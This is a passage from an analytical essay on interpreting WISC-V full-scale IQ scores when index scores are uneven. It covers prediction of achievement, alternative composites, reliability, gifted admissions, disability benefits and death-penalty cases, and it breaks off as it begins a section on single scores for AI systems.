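School achievement is a convenient standard, but it favours the FSIQ in one respect. Achievement scores often average several skills, and the FSIQ, itself an average of many abilities, is well suited to predicting such averages.

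We can see the size of this advantage by adding five school skills to the imaginary population with five indexes. Suppose *g* accounts for 36 percent of the variance in each skill, and the specific part of its matching index accounts for another 9 percent. The remaining 55 percent comes from teaching, effort and everything else, and is uncorrelated across skills.

| Score used to predict | Variance explained in one skill | Variance explained in the total of all five skills |
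|---|---|---|
| Sum of the five indexes | 36% | 74% |
| The one matching index | 40% | 45% |

Each index predicts its matching skill slightly better than the total does, but the total predicts the sum of the skills far better than an index does. A researcher who looked only at predictions of the sum would conclude that the separate abilities hardly mattered, although each skill depends on one of them.

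Reading and mathematics scores are narrower than a total score for school achievement, so the advantage in the actual studies is probably smaller than this. Slaughter's tests also covered only part of schoolwork, namely reading single words, spelling and writing, arithmetic, and working quickly through simple sentences and sums. Slaughter left out reading comprehension, partly because its subtests differed between the two editions of the achievement test. A student with excellent verbal reasoning and slow processing speed might do poorly on timed sums but well in a history seminar.

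*Predicting Achievement From WISC-V Composites*, published in 2024, used the scores of 181 children who had taken the WISC-V and a Wechsler achievement test. Verbal ability predicted most academic skills at every level of overall ability, while the other indexes predicted only some. For essay writing, the effects of working memory and processing speed depended on the child's FSIQ.

This differs from an interaction between FSIQ and scatter, but it may be closer to what clinicians have in mind. A total measure of scatter treats a child with weak working memory and a child with weak visual spatial ability as alike if their gaps are the same size. But only the first child's weakness may matter much for writing an essay. Pooling the two children could hide an effect that a study of one particular gap would find.

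Even a score that predicts equally well in two groups may not be accurate enough for a decision about one person. In Slaughter's scattered group, the expected mathematics score for a student with an FSIQ of 100 is about 93, but 95 percent of such students would score between about 70 and 116. The range is nearly as wide in the flat group. A college deciding whether a student needs help with mathematics should give the student a mathematics test, whether the profile is scattered or flat.

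When a person's scores are scattered, a clinician can foresee some of the FSIQ's errors from the index scores. If verbal comprehension is much lower than everything else, for example, the FSIQ will tend to overestimate how well the person reads. Using the FSIQ alone in such a case would be a mistake, even though on average it predicts just as well for people with scatter as for people without it.

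### Prediction and help

Defenders of profile analysis object that the school usually already knows that the child's achievement is low, so the clinician should explain the problem rather than predict it. According to Slaughter, many of these researchers hold that people with learning disabilities have characteristic patterns of cognitive strengths and weaknesses, which an overall score cannot show.

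They are right that predicting a known result is of little use, but their alternative also needs evidence, because an explanation of a child's difficulty can sound convincing and still lead to teaching that doesn't work. The obvious test is whether children learn more when teachers base lessons on the children's cognitive scores.

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Burns and colleagues found mostly small effects for academic interventions guided by cognitive scores, according to Slaughter. They concluded that cognitive tests have "little to no utility" for finding the children who need help with reading and mathematics or for deciding what help to give them.

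Critics of profile analysis cite this as a reason to concentrate on the FSIQ, but the conclusion covers cognitive measures in general, including the FSIQ. A teacher learns no more about how to teach a child fractions from an FSIQ of 97 than from a working-memory index of 82. Watkins and Canivez, who regard the FSIQ as the only WISC-V score reliable enough for clinical use, urge clinicians to consider whether scores help with treatment as well as whether they predict. The studies of scatter show that the FSIQ predicts, but they were not designed to test whether it helps anyone choose a treatment.

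The effects may be small because teaching to a child's cognitive profile does not work even when the profile is correct, or because the profiles are often wrong. De Jong's simulation showed that a significantly low index often does not reflect a real weakness in the underlying ability. If teachers relied on such scores, between a quarter and three fifths of the children would get help for a weakness they did not have. That would lower the average benefit even if the teaching worked well for the rest.

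More accurate measures of the separate abilities might therefore make the approach more useful. Until someone shows that they do, a clinician helping a struggling reader will probably learn more from a detailed reading test than from either the FSIQ or the gaps between the scores that make it up. A reading test can show whether the child has trouble sounding out words or understanding them.

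## Whether the scores reported instead are better

A clinician who declines to interpret an FSIQ still has to report something to the parents or the school, usually another score from the same test. If that score is less accurate than the FSIQ, or combines subtest scores that are just as uneven, the refusal has made matters worse.

### The other totals

Pearson's *Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children®-Fifth Edition (WISC-V) Q-global Interpretive Report* lists the extra composites a clinician can compute. The best known is the GAI, which is the FSIQ without Digit Span and Coding. The Cognitive Proficiency Index covers working memory and processing speed, which the GAI leaves out. The Nonverbal Index omits the verbal subtests and Digit Span. Two expanded indexes measure verbal and fluid ability, each with four subtests instead of two.

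These totals can differ a lot for one child. Pearson's sample child with three indexes above 130 scored 16 on Matrix Reasoning and 15 on Figure Weights, but 7 on Digit Span and 4 on Coding. The child's high verbal and visual spatial indexes suggest scores of about 16 on Similarities, Vocabulary and Block Design and 15 on Visual Puzzles. The estimates below use these scores and the correlations implied by de Jong's breakdown of the American WISC-V. The breakdown also shows how much of each total's variance comes from *g*.

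| Composite | Subtests | Main abilities left out | Variance due to *g* | The child's estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSIQ | Similarities, Vocabulary, Block Design, Matrix Reasoning, Figure Weights, Digit Span, Coding | None of the five | 81% | 120 |
| GAI | Similarities, Vocabulary, Block Design, Matrix Reasoning, Figure Weights | Working memory, processing speed | 79% | 138 |
| Nonverbal Index | Block Design, Visual Puzzles, Matrix Reasoning, Figure Weights, Picture Span, Coding | Verbal comprehension | 77% | 121 |
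| Cognitive Proficiency Index | Digit Span, Picture Span, Coding, Symbol Search | Verbal comprehension, visual spatial ability, fluid reasoning | 48% | 96 |

The child's GAI is 18 points above the FSIQ because it leaves out the subtest scores of 7 and 4. The seven FSIQ subtests sum to 90, which is 20 above the average of 70. The five GAI subtests sum to 79, which is 29 above their average of 50, so the GAI total is further above average, and over fewer subtests.

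The GAI is not a purer measure of *g* than the FSIQ, although Grieve preferred it in such cases because memory and speed subtests measure *g* poorly. Dropping two weak subtests helps, but a total of five averages out less of what is specific to each subtest and gives the two verbal subtests more weight. The FSIQ's 81 percent is close to the 82 to 83 percent that *How well is psychometric g indexed by global composites?* (Reynolds, Floyd and Niileksela, 2013) reported for the overall scores of three popular batteries.

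Such small differences are typical. *How Can General Intelligence Composites Most Accurately Index Psychometric g* compared 77 composites that varied in the number of subtests, their variety and their *g* loadings. High loadings mattered more than variety, and the gains from adding subtests began to level off at about four.

The Cognitive Proficiency Index is a much weaker measure of *g*, and for this child it has the same fault that led the clinician to reject the FSIQ. Its four subtest scores are 7, 11, 4 and 16, so an index score of 96 describes none of them well. The processing speed index has this fault too, because its score of 100 combines a Coding score of 4, at the 2nd percentile, with a Symbol Search score of 16, at the 98th. That 12-point gap is more than twice the 5 points at which some clinicians stop treating an index as a single ability.

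An expanded index reduces the influence of any one subtest. The child's fluid reasoning index is 131, but the Expanded Fluid Index adds scores of 13 on Picture Concepts and 11 on Arithmetic. If the four subtests correlate at 0.5, the expanded index is about 124. It samples reasoning more broadly but still leaves out the child's other abilities.

### Choosing the score after seeing the results

A child who is strongest in memory and speed has a GAI below the FSIQ, because the GAI leaves those two areas out. Clinicians following the 23-point rule would use the GAI for that child too, but few parents would ask for the lower score. If clinicians switch only when it raises the score, the scores they report will be too high on average.

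If every clinician reported the higher of the FSIQ and GAI, the average score would rise only slightly. De Jong's breakdown implies that the two correlate at about 0.96 and that a typical child's scores are about 3 points apart, so the average reported score would be between 101 and 102 instead of 100. The effect is larger at a cut-off. About 23 children in 1,000 have an FSIQ of at least 130, but about 28 in 1,000 have either an FSIQ or a GAI that high. Nearly a quarter more children would therefore pass with no change in anyone's ability, and some more would pass with each further composite the clinician could choose from.

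The FSIQ also depends on a choice of subtests, but Pearson made that choice before anyone tested the child. If the FSIQ used Symbol Search instead of Coding, the sample child would gain about 12 points. Another child would lose as many, so fixing the choice in advance doesn't favour any particular child.

Grieder, Bünger and colleagues (2021), in *Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites*, compared totals based on more or fewer subtests from the same testing. They used the norm groups of three German-language batteries (1,622 to 2,109 people each). The group averages were almost identical. For individuals, the average difference ranged from 3.7 points, between totals of fourteen and seven subtests, to 8.1 points, between totals of ten and two. The largest difference for any one person was 39 points.

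Among people whose totals disagreed by more than the median, the totals often predicted school grades less well, although results varied between batteries and one of these groups had only 35 people. Most comparisons involved screening scores made from two subtests, so the GAI should usually be closer to the FSIQ than those scores were. Even so, two totals meant to measure general intelligence are not interchangeable for an individual.

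A clinician can avoid the selection problem by choosing the composite for a reason known before the testing. The Nonverbal Index makes sense for a child who has just begun to learn English, whatever the other scores are. Autism may be another reason. Pediatrics Nationwide's *Validity of the WISC-V Intelligence Testing in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports that Stephenson and colleagues found possible bias in autistic children's working memory and processing speed scores, while the GAI was equally valid for children with and without autism. They recommend that clinicians routinely report the GAI for autistic children. That includes those whose GAI is lower than their FSIQ, so the policy does not favour high scores.

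This is a better argument for the GAI than scatter is, because it identifies a problem with the subtests being dropped. Scatter alone doesn't show such a problem, since a low working memory score may be accurate.

### The publisher's advice and the evidence on prediction

Pearson's 2010 guidance on the GAI, written for the WISC-IV, says the score exists because of how schools decided who qualified for special education. Most school districts required a large gap between ability and achievement. Poor working memory or slow processing can lower both a child's achievement and the FSIQ, so the gap shrinks and the child may not qualify. For example, a reading score of 80 is 15 points below an FSIQ of 95 but 24 points below a GAI of 104.

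The guidance suggests that clinicians consider the GAI in four situations, among others:

1. Verbal comprehension and working memory differ by an amount that is both significant and unusual.
2. Perceptual reasoning and processing speed differ by such an amount.
3. Working memory and processing speed differ by such an amount.
4. The subtests within working memory or within processing speed are unusually far apart.

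This is stricter than the 23-point rule in one respect, because a gap has to be rare as well as larger than measurement error. Pearson also warns that the GAI is "not necessarily a more valid estimate" of overall ability than the FSIQ. Two children with the same GAI but very different memory and speed scores will probably perform quite differently in class, so the clinician should still report and interpret those scores. Pearson's *WISC®–V Canadian Frequently Asked Questions* presents the new ancillary scores as additions to the main indexes and the FSIQ rather than replacements.

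Clinicians most often want the GAI for gifted children with uneven scores. Rowe, Kingsley and Thompson (2010), in *Predictive Ability of the General Ability Index (GAI) Versus the Full Scale*, studied 88 children tested for gifted programmes, all of whom had significant gaps between their WISC-IV indexes. Both the GAI and the FSIQ predicted reading and mathematics, but the FSIQ explained more of the variance.

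Working memory seems to account for the difference. Working memory and verbal comprehension each explained variance in both subjects that the other indexes did not, while processing speed and perceptual reasoning added nothing significant beyond those two. A clinician who switched to the GAI would have dropped the working memory score and kept the less useful perceptual reasoning score.

This is only one study of 88 children. Memory and speed also made up four of the ten FSIQ subtests on the WISC-IV, compared with two of seven on the WISC-V, so the FSIQ's advantage may have changed. Still, the study undermines the idea that the GAI is the fairer measure for gifted children with uneven scores, at least if fairness means predicting how they will do at school. The GAI may still be the better score for deciding whether a child can follow advanced reasoning, if the teacher is willing to help with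 the memory load.

### What an index score measures

The remaining option is to report the five indexes and no total. But each index score is also a mixture. It reflects both *g* and the broad ability the index is named after, along with measurement error and skills that only one of its two subtests requires. Omega coefficients estimate how large these parts are. De Jong's figures for the American WISC-V allow a worked example for the verbal comprehension index.

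1. On Similarities, *g* accounts for 47.4 percent of the variance and verbal ability apart from *g* for 19.6 percent. On Vocabulary, the figures are 48.6 and 20.4 percent.
2. The square roots of these shares are the loadings. They are 0.688 and 0.697 for *g*, and 0.443 and 0.452 for verbal ability.
3. When the clinician adds the two subtests, the loadings add up too, and squaring the sum gives the variance. The part from *g* is (0.688 + 0.697)² = 1.92, and the part from verbal ability is (0.443 + 0.452)² = 0.80.
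4. The two subtests do not share the rest, which is 33 percent of the variance on one and 31 percent on the other. It adds 0.64.
5. The total variance is 1.92 + 0.80 + 0.64 = 3.36.

Omega is the share from *g* and the broad ability together. Omega-hierarchical is the share from the one thing the score is meant to measure:

omega = (1.92 + 0.80) / 3.36 = 0.81

omega-hierarchical = 0.80 / 3.36 = 0.24

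For an overall score, the one thing is *g*, so omega-hierarchical is the share from *g*.

Watkins and Canivez calculated omega and omega-hierarchical for the norm group of 2,200 children and compared them with published results for 2,512 children from clinics. They require an omega of at least 0.80 for reliability, and an omega-hierarchical of at least 0.50, preferably 0.75.

| Score | Omega, norm group | Omega, clinics | Omega-hierarchical, norm group | Omega-hierarchical, clinics |
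|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Verbal comprehension | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Visual spatial | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Fluid reasoning | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Processing speed | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Only the overall score meets both minimums. Verbal comprehension is precise enough but mostly reflects *g*. Processing speed reaches the second minimum in the norm group but not in the clinics, where psychologists would use it. Watkins and Canivez therefore trust only the FSIQ, although their figures are for a total of all ten main subtests. For the seven subtests that make up the FSIQ, de Jong's breakdown gives 0.87 and 0.81, which still meet the minimums.

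Judged by omega, a clinician who withholds the FSIQ and interprets the five indexes replaces the test's best score with five worse ones. But omega is a harsh standard because it counts a skill that only one subtest requires as if it were noise. The fluid reasoning index has an omega of 0.63, yet de Jong attributes only 6.5 percent of its variance to measurement error and 30 percent to skills specific to Matrix Reasoning or Figure Weights. The score is therefore fairly precise, but it is uncertain which ability it measures.

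De Jong also questions whether anyone should remove *g* before judging an index. A vocabulary test is arguably the best measure of vocabulary, however strongly it correlates with *g*. Some theories have no *g* to remove. In the mutualism theory, for example, test scores correlate positively because different abilities help each other grow.

The objection is good when the clinician only wants to say that a child knows few words. It is weaker when the claim is that the child's verbal ability is lower than the rest of the profile would suggest, because that claim is about what is left after removing *g*. De Jong therefore partly defends the index scores, but not the profile of gaps. In the simulation, a weakness on an index made a weakness in the underlying ability only 1.3 to 2.4 times as likely. The simulation included no school results, so it cannot show whether real weaknesses affect a child's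 learning.

### Four abilities or five

Omega also depends on the factor model used to calculate it, and researchers disagree about how many broad abilities the WISC-V measures. In *Exploratory Factor Analyses of the French WISC-V*, Lecerf and Canivez (2021) analysed the French norm group in five age bands using exploratory factor analysis, which groups subtests according to their correlations. Four factors were enough in every age band, and the visual spatial and fluid reasoning subtests did not form separate groups. The general factor accounted for most of the variance the subtests shared, and Lecerf and Canivez support the "primary and likely exclusive" interpretation of the FSIQ.

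They point out that in the publisher's own model of the French test, the standardised path from *g* to fluid reasoning is greater than 1. In a model like this, the path should work as a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, so the model probably contains more factors than the data support.

Reynolds and Keith (2017), in *Multi-group and hierarchical confirmatory factor analysis of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale*, reached a different conclusion about the American test. They used confirmatory analysis, specifying the groups beforehand and checking how well they fit, and found that both *g* and five broad abilities were needed to explain the correlations. They also found that the test measured the same things from age 6 to 16 and that the composites correlated well with the abilities they are supposed to measure.

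The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Reynolds and Keith found that fluid reasoning was nearly identical to *g*, that it correlated with visual spatial ability beyond what *g* explained, and that the FSIQ was very strongly related to *g*. Their finding about the composites is compatible with low omega-hierarchical values. In a hierarchical model the verbal factor includes the influence of *g*, and the verbal index correlates with that whole factor at √0.81, or 0.90. Its correlation with the part of the factor that is independent of *g* is √0.24, or 0.49. One side reports how well the index measures verbal ability as people ordinarily understand it, and the other reports how well it measures the part of verbal ability that is independent of *g*.

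Clinicians risk treating visual spatial ability and fluid reasoning as separate strengths. If they are largely one ability, a gap between them probably reflects the particular tasks used, and a child who scores high on both has one strength rather than two.

### Reporting the total with the profile

A clinician can report both the FSIQ and the indexes, as Pearson's reports do. The boy's clinician could say that his overall score is average but his working memory score is low, so no one should infer from the overall score that his working memory is average.

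The interval around his FSIQ, 91 to 103, should probably be wider. Grieder and colleagues recommend basing it on how much scores change when people retake the test, or on reliability for the person's age and IQ level, instead of one figure for consistency within a single testing. On one of their batteries, the interval for the seven-subtest total was 10 points wide by the usual method and 19 points wide using retests about three weeks apart. The usual intervals around two totals from the same testing overlapped for as few as 61 percent of people, while the retest intervals overlapped for at least 94 percent.

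Differences between scores need even more caution. Watkins and Canivez cite a median reliability of 0.81 for differences between WISC-V composites and 0.70 for differences between subtests, and these differences often shrink over the years. A gap is therefore reason to suspect a real difference in ability but seldom enough to confirm one, so the next step is to retest the ability in question with different tasks.

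The child with the high GAI shows why. The child's working memory index was 94, while three other scores were above 130. That index comes from a 7 on Digit Span and an 11 on Picture Span. But Pearson's report also includes a 16 on Letter-Number Sequencing, in which the child hears a mixture of letters and numbers and repeats them in order. A general weakness in working memory would be hard to reconcile with that score. The clinician would do better to ask what went wrong on Digit Span, and would have less reason to drop working memory from the total.

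A clinician who gives enough subtests will eventually find a low score, so further testing can bring back the problem of choosing scores after seeing them. De Jong recommends forming hypotheses about the child's actual difficulty before testing, though he doubts that the index gaps are valid enough to test even those. He adds that an absolute weakness often matters more than a relative one. The second child's 94 for working memory is 37 points below the fluid reasoning score but within the ordinary range for that age. The boy's 82 is only 12 points below his fluid reasoning score, but he is more likely to lose track of the teacher's instructions.

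## When a school, agency or court needs one number

A clinician can give parents the FSIQ and the indexes together and explain how they fit, but a school with limited places in its gifted programme has to either admit the child or not. Benefit agencies and courts also have to decide yes or no, and they usually start from an FSIQ cut-off. Common cut-offs are 130 for giftedness and 70 for intellectual disability, two standard deviations above and below the mean.

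A total suits some of these decisions better than others. It can hide the strength that qualifies a student for an advanced class, or the deficit that qualifies a slow writer for extra time. But it is the natural measure of intellectual disability, which is by definition a low overall level. The choice of score can decide the outcome for someone with an uneven profile but hardly matters for someone with a flat one.

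### Gifted programmes

One American child scored 150 for verbal comprehension, at the 99.9th percentile, and 66 for processing speed, at the 1st. The child's full-scale IQ was 117. The psychologists who describe the case expect a school to consider 117 too low for its gifted programme and too high to justify disability adjustments. They do not report what the child's school decided.

If the two indexes correlate at 0.33, as de Jong's breakdown implies, fewer than one child in a million would have a verbal score at least 84 points above their processing speed score. A clinician should first look for a scoring error, or for a problem with vision or hand movements. If the scores are valid, the child probably needs harder reading and a keyboard or some other way to avoid handwriting. The FSIQ is little help in deciding on either.

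Members of an assessment group within the National Association for Gifted Children published the case in 2026, along with WISC-V results for 390 children from seven US sites. The children's mean FSIQ was 126.6, and their mean index scores ranged from 131.8 for verbal comprehension to 105.8 for processing speed. For 73 percent of the children, the highest and lowest indexes were at least 23 points apart. The researchers call the FSIQ uninterpretable for all of these children, relying on the 2004 rule and the DSM-5's warning about discrepant subtests.

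The 73 percent is less striking given that the simple model predicts such a gap in 54 percent of all children. The sample also favoured uneven profiles. The sites specialised in gifted children, and most of the children were tested at their parents' request, sometimes after a school had turned the child down. To enter the study, a child needed only one broad composite score at or above the 90th percentile, however low the others were. The researchers warn that the sample does not represent gifted children in general.

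They also helped to shape the policy they defend. The association based its 2018 WISC-V position statement on their data, eight years before the full study came out, and some of the researchers had asked the publisher to create one of the scores the statement recommends. This doesn't make their figures wrong, but the study has no data on how children fared after a school admitted them on one score or another, and only such data would test the policy.

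The association holds that schools should not require an FSIQ. A child should be able to qualify with any one of six scores: the FSIQ, the GAI, the Nonverbal Index, the expanded verbal index, the expanded fluid index, or an expanded GAI made from eight subtests of verbal, visual and mathematical reasoning. A score below the school's cut-off should also count if it falls within the confidence interval around the cut-off.

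Both provisions would let in many more children. With a standard error of 3 points, the 95 percent interval around a cut-off of 130 extends down to about 124. About 23 children in 1,000 have an FSIQ of at least 130, and about 55 have an FSIQ of at least 124. Allowing a choice of scores has a similar effect. In the simple model with four indexes, about 49 children in 1,000 reach 130 on at least one of the verbal index, the perceptual index and the FSIQ.

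A school with a fixed number of places would then have to raise the cut-off or find another way to choose. Some children who are very good at everything would lose their places to children who are outstanding at one thing. That seems right for a class in creative writing, but less so for a programme that speeds up every subject.

It is also unclear how much the alternative scores help the children they are meant for. The sample's mean GAI was 128.9, only 2.3 points above the mean FSIQ. The mean expanded verbal index was higher, at 132.9, but not every child took the required subtests. Clinicians sometimes added subtests to demonstrate a strength, so the children who took them may have had stronger verbal skills than the rest.

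The researchers' better suggestion is to match the score to the programme, using verbal scores for advanced language work and other scores for mathematics or science. A school could go further and test students in the subject itself, since a matching index score may predict a school skill only slightly better than the full-scale IQ does.

When a school relies on the FSIQ, its decisions also depend on the test's edition. When the WISC-IV replaced the WISC-III in 2003, the weight of working memory and processing speed in the FSIQ rose from 20 to 40 percent. One boy with ADHD had an FSIQ of 145 on the old edition and 115 on the new one. Some teachers took this as proof that he had never been so bright, and he lost his place in gifted services. The new weights probably explain only part of the drop. Even if his memory and speed scores were 70 points below his reasoning scores, the new weights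 would account for fewer than 20 of the 30 points.

### Disability benefits

People with an intellectual disability can qualify for US Social Security disability benefits if they meet several requirements, one of which is a low IQ. The Social Security Administration's *Using Intelligence Tests to Evaluate Cognitive Disorders, Including Intellectual Disorder* (2023) sets out how staff should apply it. A person meets the IQ requirement with either:

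1. an FSIQ of 70 or below, or
2. an FSIQ of 71 to 75, together with a verbal or performance (nonverbal) score of 70 or below from the same sitting.

Low scores for working memory or processing speed do not count for the second route. Staff may not adjust a score for measurement error, because the agency believes the second route already covers people who score slightly above 70. But that route helps only people with a low verbal or nonverbal score, whereas measurement error affects everyone's score.

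Three imaginary people show the consequences. The calculation assumes a test with four indexes that count equally and correlate at 0.5.

| Verbal | Perceptual | Working memory | Processing speed | FSIQ | Meets the IQ requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 77 | 77 | 77 | 71 | No |
| 69 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 74 | Yes |
| 83 | 83 | 69 | 83 | 74 | No |

The person with the lowest FSIQ fails because none of the separate scores is low enough. The other two have the same FSIQ and the same amount of scatter, but only the one with a verbal weakness passes. Someone who fails may still qualify under the agency's rules for other disorders.

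An earlier version of the rule, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma in *Robles v. Commissioner of Social Security* (2014), was more generous. It accepted a verbal, performance or full-scale IQ of 60 to 70 if the person also had another significant impairment. A low verbal or performance score could therefore meet the IQ requirement however high the FSIQ was.

The limits in the present rule closely match those in the National Research Council's *Mental Retardation* (2002), a report on eligibility for these benefits whose title uses the term of the time. The report's committee decided against keeping the existing practice, partly because it favoured Wechsler tests. The committee also decided against allowing only the total score, because the change would disrupt the system and because a total is sometimes a "meaningless artifact".

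The committee decided to use the total routinely and a part score only when the total's validity was in doubt. The part score had to be 70 or below, and nobody with a total above 75 could qualify. The committee accepted only part scores that measure *g* well, which excluded working memory and processing speed.

The committee's examples of doubtful totals mostly involve a specific reason to distrust one of the parts. For example, limited English or a speech disorder may lower a person's verbal score and therefore the total. The committee also wanted a gap to be statistically significant and to occur in fewer than about a quarter of people, which is a loose definition of rare. The agency's current rule is looser still, since a person with an FSIQ of 71 to 75 can use a low part score without any evidence that the total is invalid.

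One committee member, Keith Widaman, dissented from the upper limit. He argued that verbal ability and fluid reasoning are both broad enough that a score of 70 or below on either should be sufficient, whatever the total. The majority replied that someone with one score near 70 and another in the average range probably does not have an intellectual disability.

The simple model with four indexes gives a rough idea of how many people each approach would cover, before anyone considers the other requirements:

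| IQ requirement | People in 1,000 who would meet it |
|---|---|
| FSIQ of 70 or below | 23 |
| The present rule | 31 |
| Verbal, perceptual or full-scale score of 70 or below | 49 |

Widaman's proposal and the older practice would therefore cover about twice as many people as the FSIQ alone. The disagreement is mostly about the purpose of the benefit. The majority's limit makes sense if the benefit is for people with low overall ability. If it is for people whose limited abilities keep them from working, one severe weakness might be enough to qualify, but then it is hard to see why a severe weakness in working memory should not count.

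### Death-penalty cases

Scatter within one test and differences between tests can both matter in US death-penalty cases, but they raise separate problems. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) summarises the law. In 2002 the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities and left the states to decide who qualifies. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), it struck down a rigid cut-off of 70 because an IQ score is imprecise. If the range of error around a score reaches 70 or below, a court cannot reject a claim of intellectual disability because of that score alone and must consider how the person copes with daily life.

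The Court did not explain what to do with several scores. Joseph Smith, convicted of murder in Alabama, had five scores from tests taken over about 35 years: 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. For a finding of intellectual disability, Alabama requires an IQ of 70 or below, serious difficulties in daily life, and onset before age 18. The federal trial judge noted that Smith's lowest score could mean an IQ of 69 and called the case close. After considering evidence about his schooling and daily life, the judge found him intellectually disabled, and an appeals court agreed.

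Alabama appealed again, but on 21 May 2026 the US Supreme Court dismissed the case, *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), without deciding how courts should treat several IQ scores for one person. The New Republic infers from the separate opinions that the vote was five to four. The decision in Smith's favour stands, so Alabama cannot execute him. States remain free to choose their own methods for handling several scores.

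The parties and justices discussed several methods, which give different results for Smith:

| Method | Result | Does it reach 70? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score, with one standard error | 72 (69–75) | Yes |
| Median | 74 | No |
| Average | 74.6 | No |
| Highest score | 78 | No |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.85 | 72.9 (70.1–75.7) | No |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.80 | 72.3 (69.4–75.2) | Yes |

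None of the experts in the case calculated a composite. The two in the table use the method that turns subtests into an FSIQ, with an assumed standard error of 3 for every test. With correlations of 0.85, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The scores are 25, 26, 28, 22 and 26 points below the mean, which makes 127 in total.
2. The standard deviation of the sum is 15 × √(5 + 20 × 0.85), or 70.4.
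3. Smith's sum is therefore 127 / 70.4 = 1.80 standard deviations below the mean, which is 72.9 on the IQ scale.
4. The standard error of the composite is 15 × √(5 × 3²) / 70.4, or 1.43, and 1.96 times that gives the 95 percent interval.

Justice Alito, who wrote the main dissent, describes composites as mathematically rigorous and would let courts reject a claim when the interval stays above 70. The outcome for Smith would depend on whether his tests correlate at more than about 0.84, which is hard to know for tests given decades apart. It would also depend on the interval's width, since with one standard error instead of 1.96, neither composite's interval would reach down to 70. Alito notes that *Hall* did not specify a confidence level.

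Choosing the lowest or highest score is worse, because the bias grows with the number of tests. Suppose a person's true score is 75 and the standard error is 3. A score of 73 or below is low enough that subtracting one standard error gives 70 or less. The chance of scoring that low is about 25 percent on one test, but it rises to 77 percent for at least one of five tests. A court that looked only at the highest score would make the opposite mistake, since someone with a true score of 68 has a 77 percent chance of scoring above 70 at least once in five tests.

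Alito is therefore right that a court should not base its decision on the bottom of the range around the lowest score. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the dismissal, does not defend that method either. She says the lower courts considered all the scores together with the experts' judgement, and that no party had shown that one formula was required.

An IQ score can overestimate someone's ability. Alito also argues that higher scores are usually more accurate, because tiredness, anxiety or lack of effort can lower a score, and he quotes a psychiatrist who sees "no reason why" a test would overestimate someone. But the Social Security Administration warns its staff that scores can rise when someone retakes the same test. The National Research Council reports that scores also rise by about 3 points for every decade since a test's publisher collected its norms, so a test with 20-year-old norms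 would give a score about 6 points too high, enough to change the result near a cut-off of 70.

The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities argued the opposite, telling the Court that when all of a person's scores are near the boundary, the true score may be even lower because of regression to the mean. For a single test, regression to the mean works in the other direction, and the best estimate of the true score is closer to 100 than the observed score. But an estimate based on several low scores does fall below their average, because of the composite score extremity effect. Both of Smith's composites are lower than four of his five scores.

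The state's expert, who gave Smith the most recent of the five tests, testified that one had to look for "subtest scatter" before interpreting Smith's total of 74. He thought the scatter pointed to a learning disability rather than an intellectual one, and put Smith's true ability in the low average range. He also relied on Smith's other scores and records, and on talking to him.

This is the clinical argument against the FSIQ, and in this case it would have helped the state execute someone. The evidence on scatter gives it little support. Uneven scores alone do not raise the best estimate of overall ability. To move a score of 74 into the low average range, an expert would need a reason to think particular low scores were invalid, or other evidence that the total was too low.

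An expert could cite Smith's uneven profile in court as evidence against a disability, but the same profile could have helped him if he had applied for disability benefits. An FSIQ of 74 meets the IQ requirement for benefits only if a verbal or nonverbal score is 70 or below.

The justices also disagree about how much an IQ score should decide. Alito fears that without clear rules a defendant's life will depend on which expert the judge believes, and the lower courts admitted that this largely decided Smith's case. Sotomayor relies on the Court's statement in *Hall* that intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number". A formula would make decisions more predictable, but experts could still argue over what to put into it, as Smith's composites show.

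### Autism and the choice of test

Smith's five totals were within 6 points of each other. For some autistic people, the score depends much more on which test they take. In 2007, Dawson and colleagues compared the Wechsler scores of 38 autistic children with their scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the child picks the missing piece of a pattern and hardly needs language. On average, the children scored 30 percentile points higher on the Raven test, and some scored more than 70 points higher. Children without autism showed no such difference. Dawson and colleagues concluded that researchers had underestimated the intelligence of autistic people.

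A gain of 30 percentile points can correspond to quite different gains in IQ. A child who moves from the 35th percentile to the 65th gains about 12 IQ points, while one who moves from the 2nd to the 32nd gains about 24, going from below 70 to the average range.

In 2009, Bölte and colleagues gave the Wechsler and Raven tests to 48 autistic people and found that the Raven advantage was much smaller than previously reported and limited to those with Wechsler IQs below 85. They recommended the Wechsler test as the first choice for autistic people with higher scores and suggested adding the Raven test for those with lower scores, the group for whom a cut-off of 70 matters most.

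The higher score is not necessarily more accurate. The Raven test uses one kind of task, and the National Research Council recommends testing several abilities when a decision has serious consequences. An autistic child who reasons well about patterns but struggles to understand speech could score high on the Raven test and low on the Wechsler test without any error in either. This resembles scatter within a battery, except that the Raven score leaves out the child's weaker abilities instead of averaging them into a total.

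Autism does not seem to change how scatter affects the FSIQ's predictions, although the evidence is limited. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in this effect between their 40 autistic patients and the other 36. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a difference, and it did not compare the WISC-V with any other intelligence test.

The Social Security Administration can pay for a nonverbal test when someone cannot take a standard one, for example because of a significant language impairment. A low score on the nonverbal test can count as equivalent to meeting the IQ requirement. But an autistic applicant with strong pattern reasoning may score well above 70 on such a test and still be unable to follow spoken instructions at work. The same high score could be a good reason for a school to give a child a chance in a mathematics class.

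## Single scores for AI systems and the uneven abilities beneath them

Schools and courts want a single score to make decisions about individual people, while AI researchers want one mainly to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people across all mental tasks. There is no agreed test for AGI. In September 2026 the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA announced that it had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he did not say which definition or test he was using.

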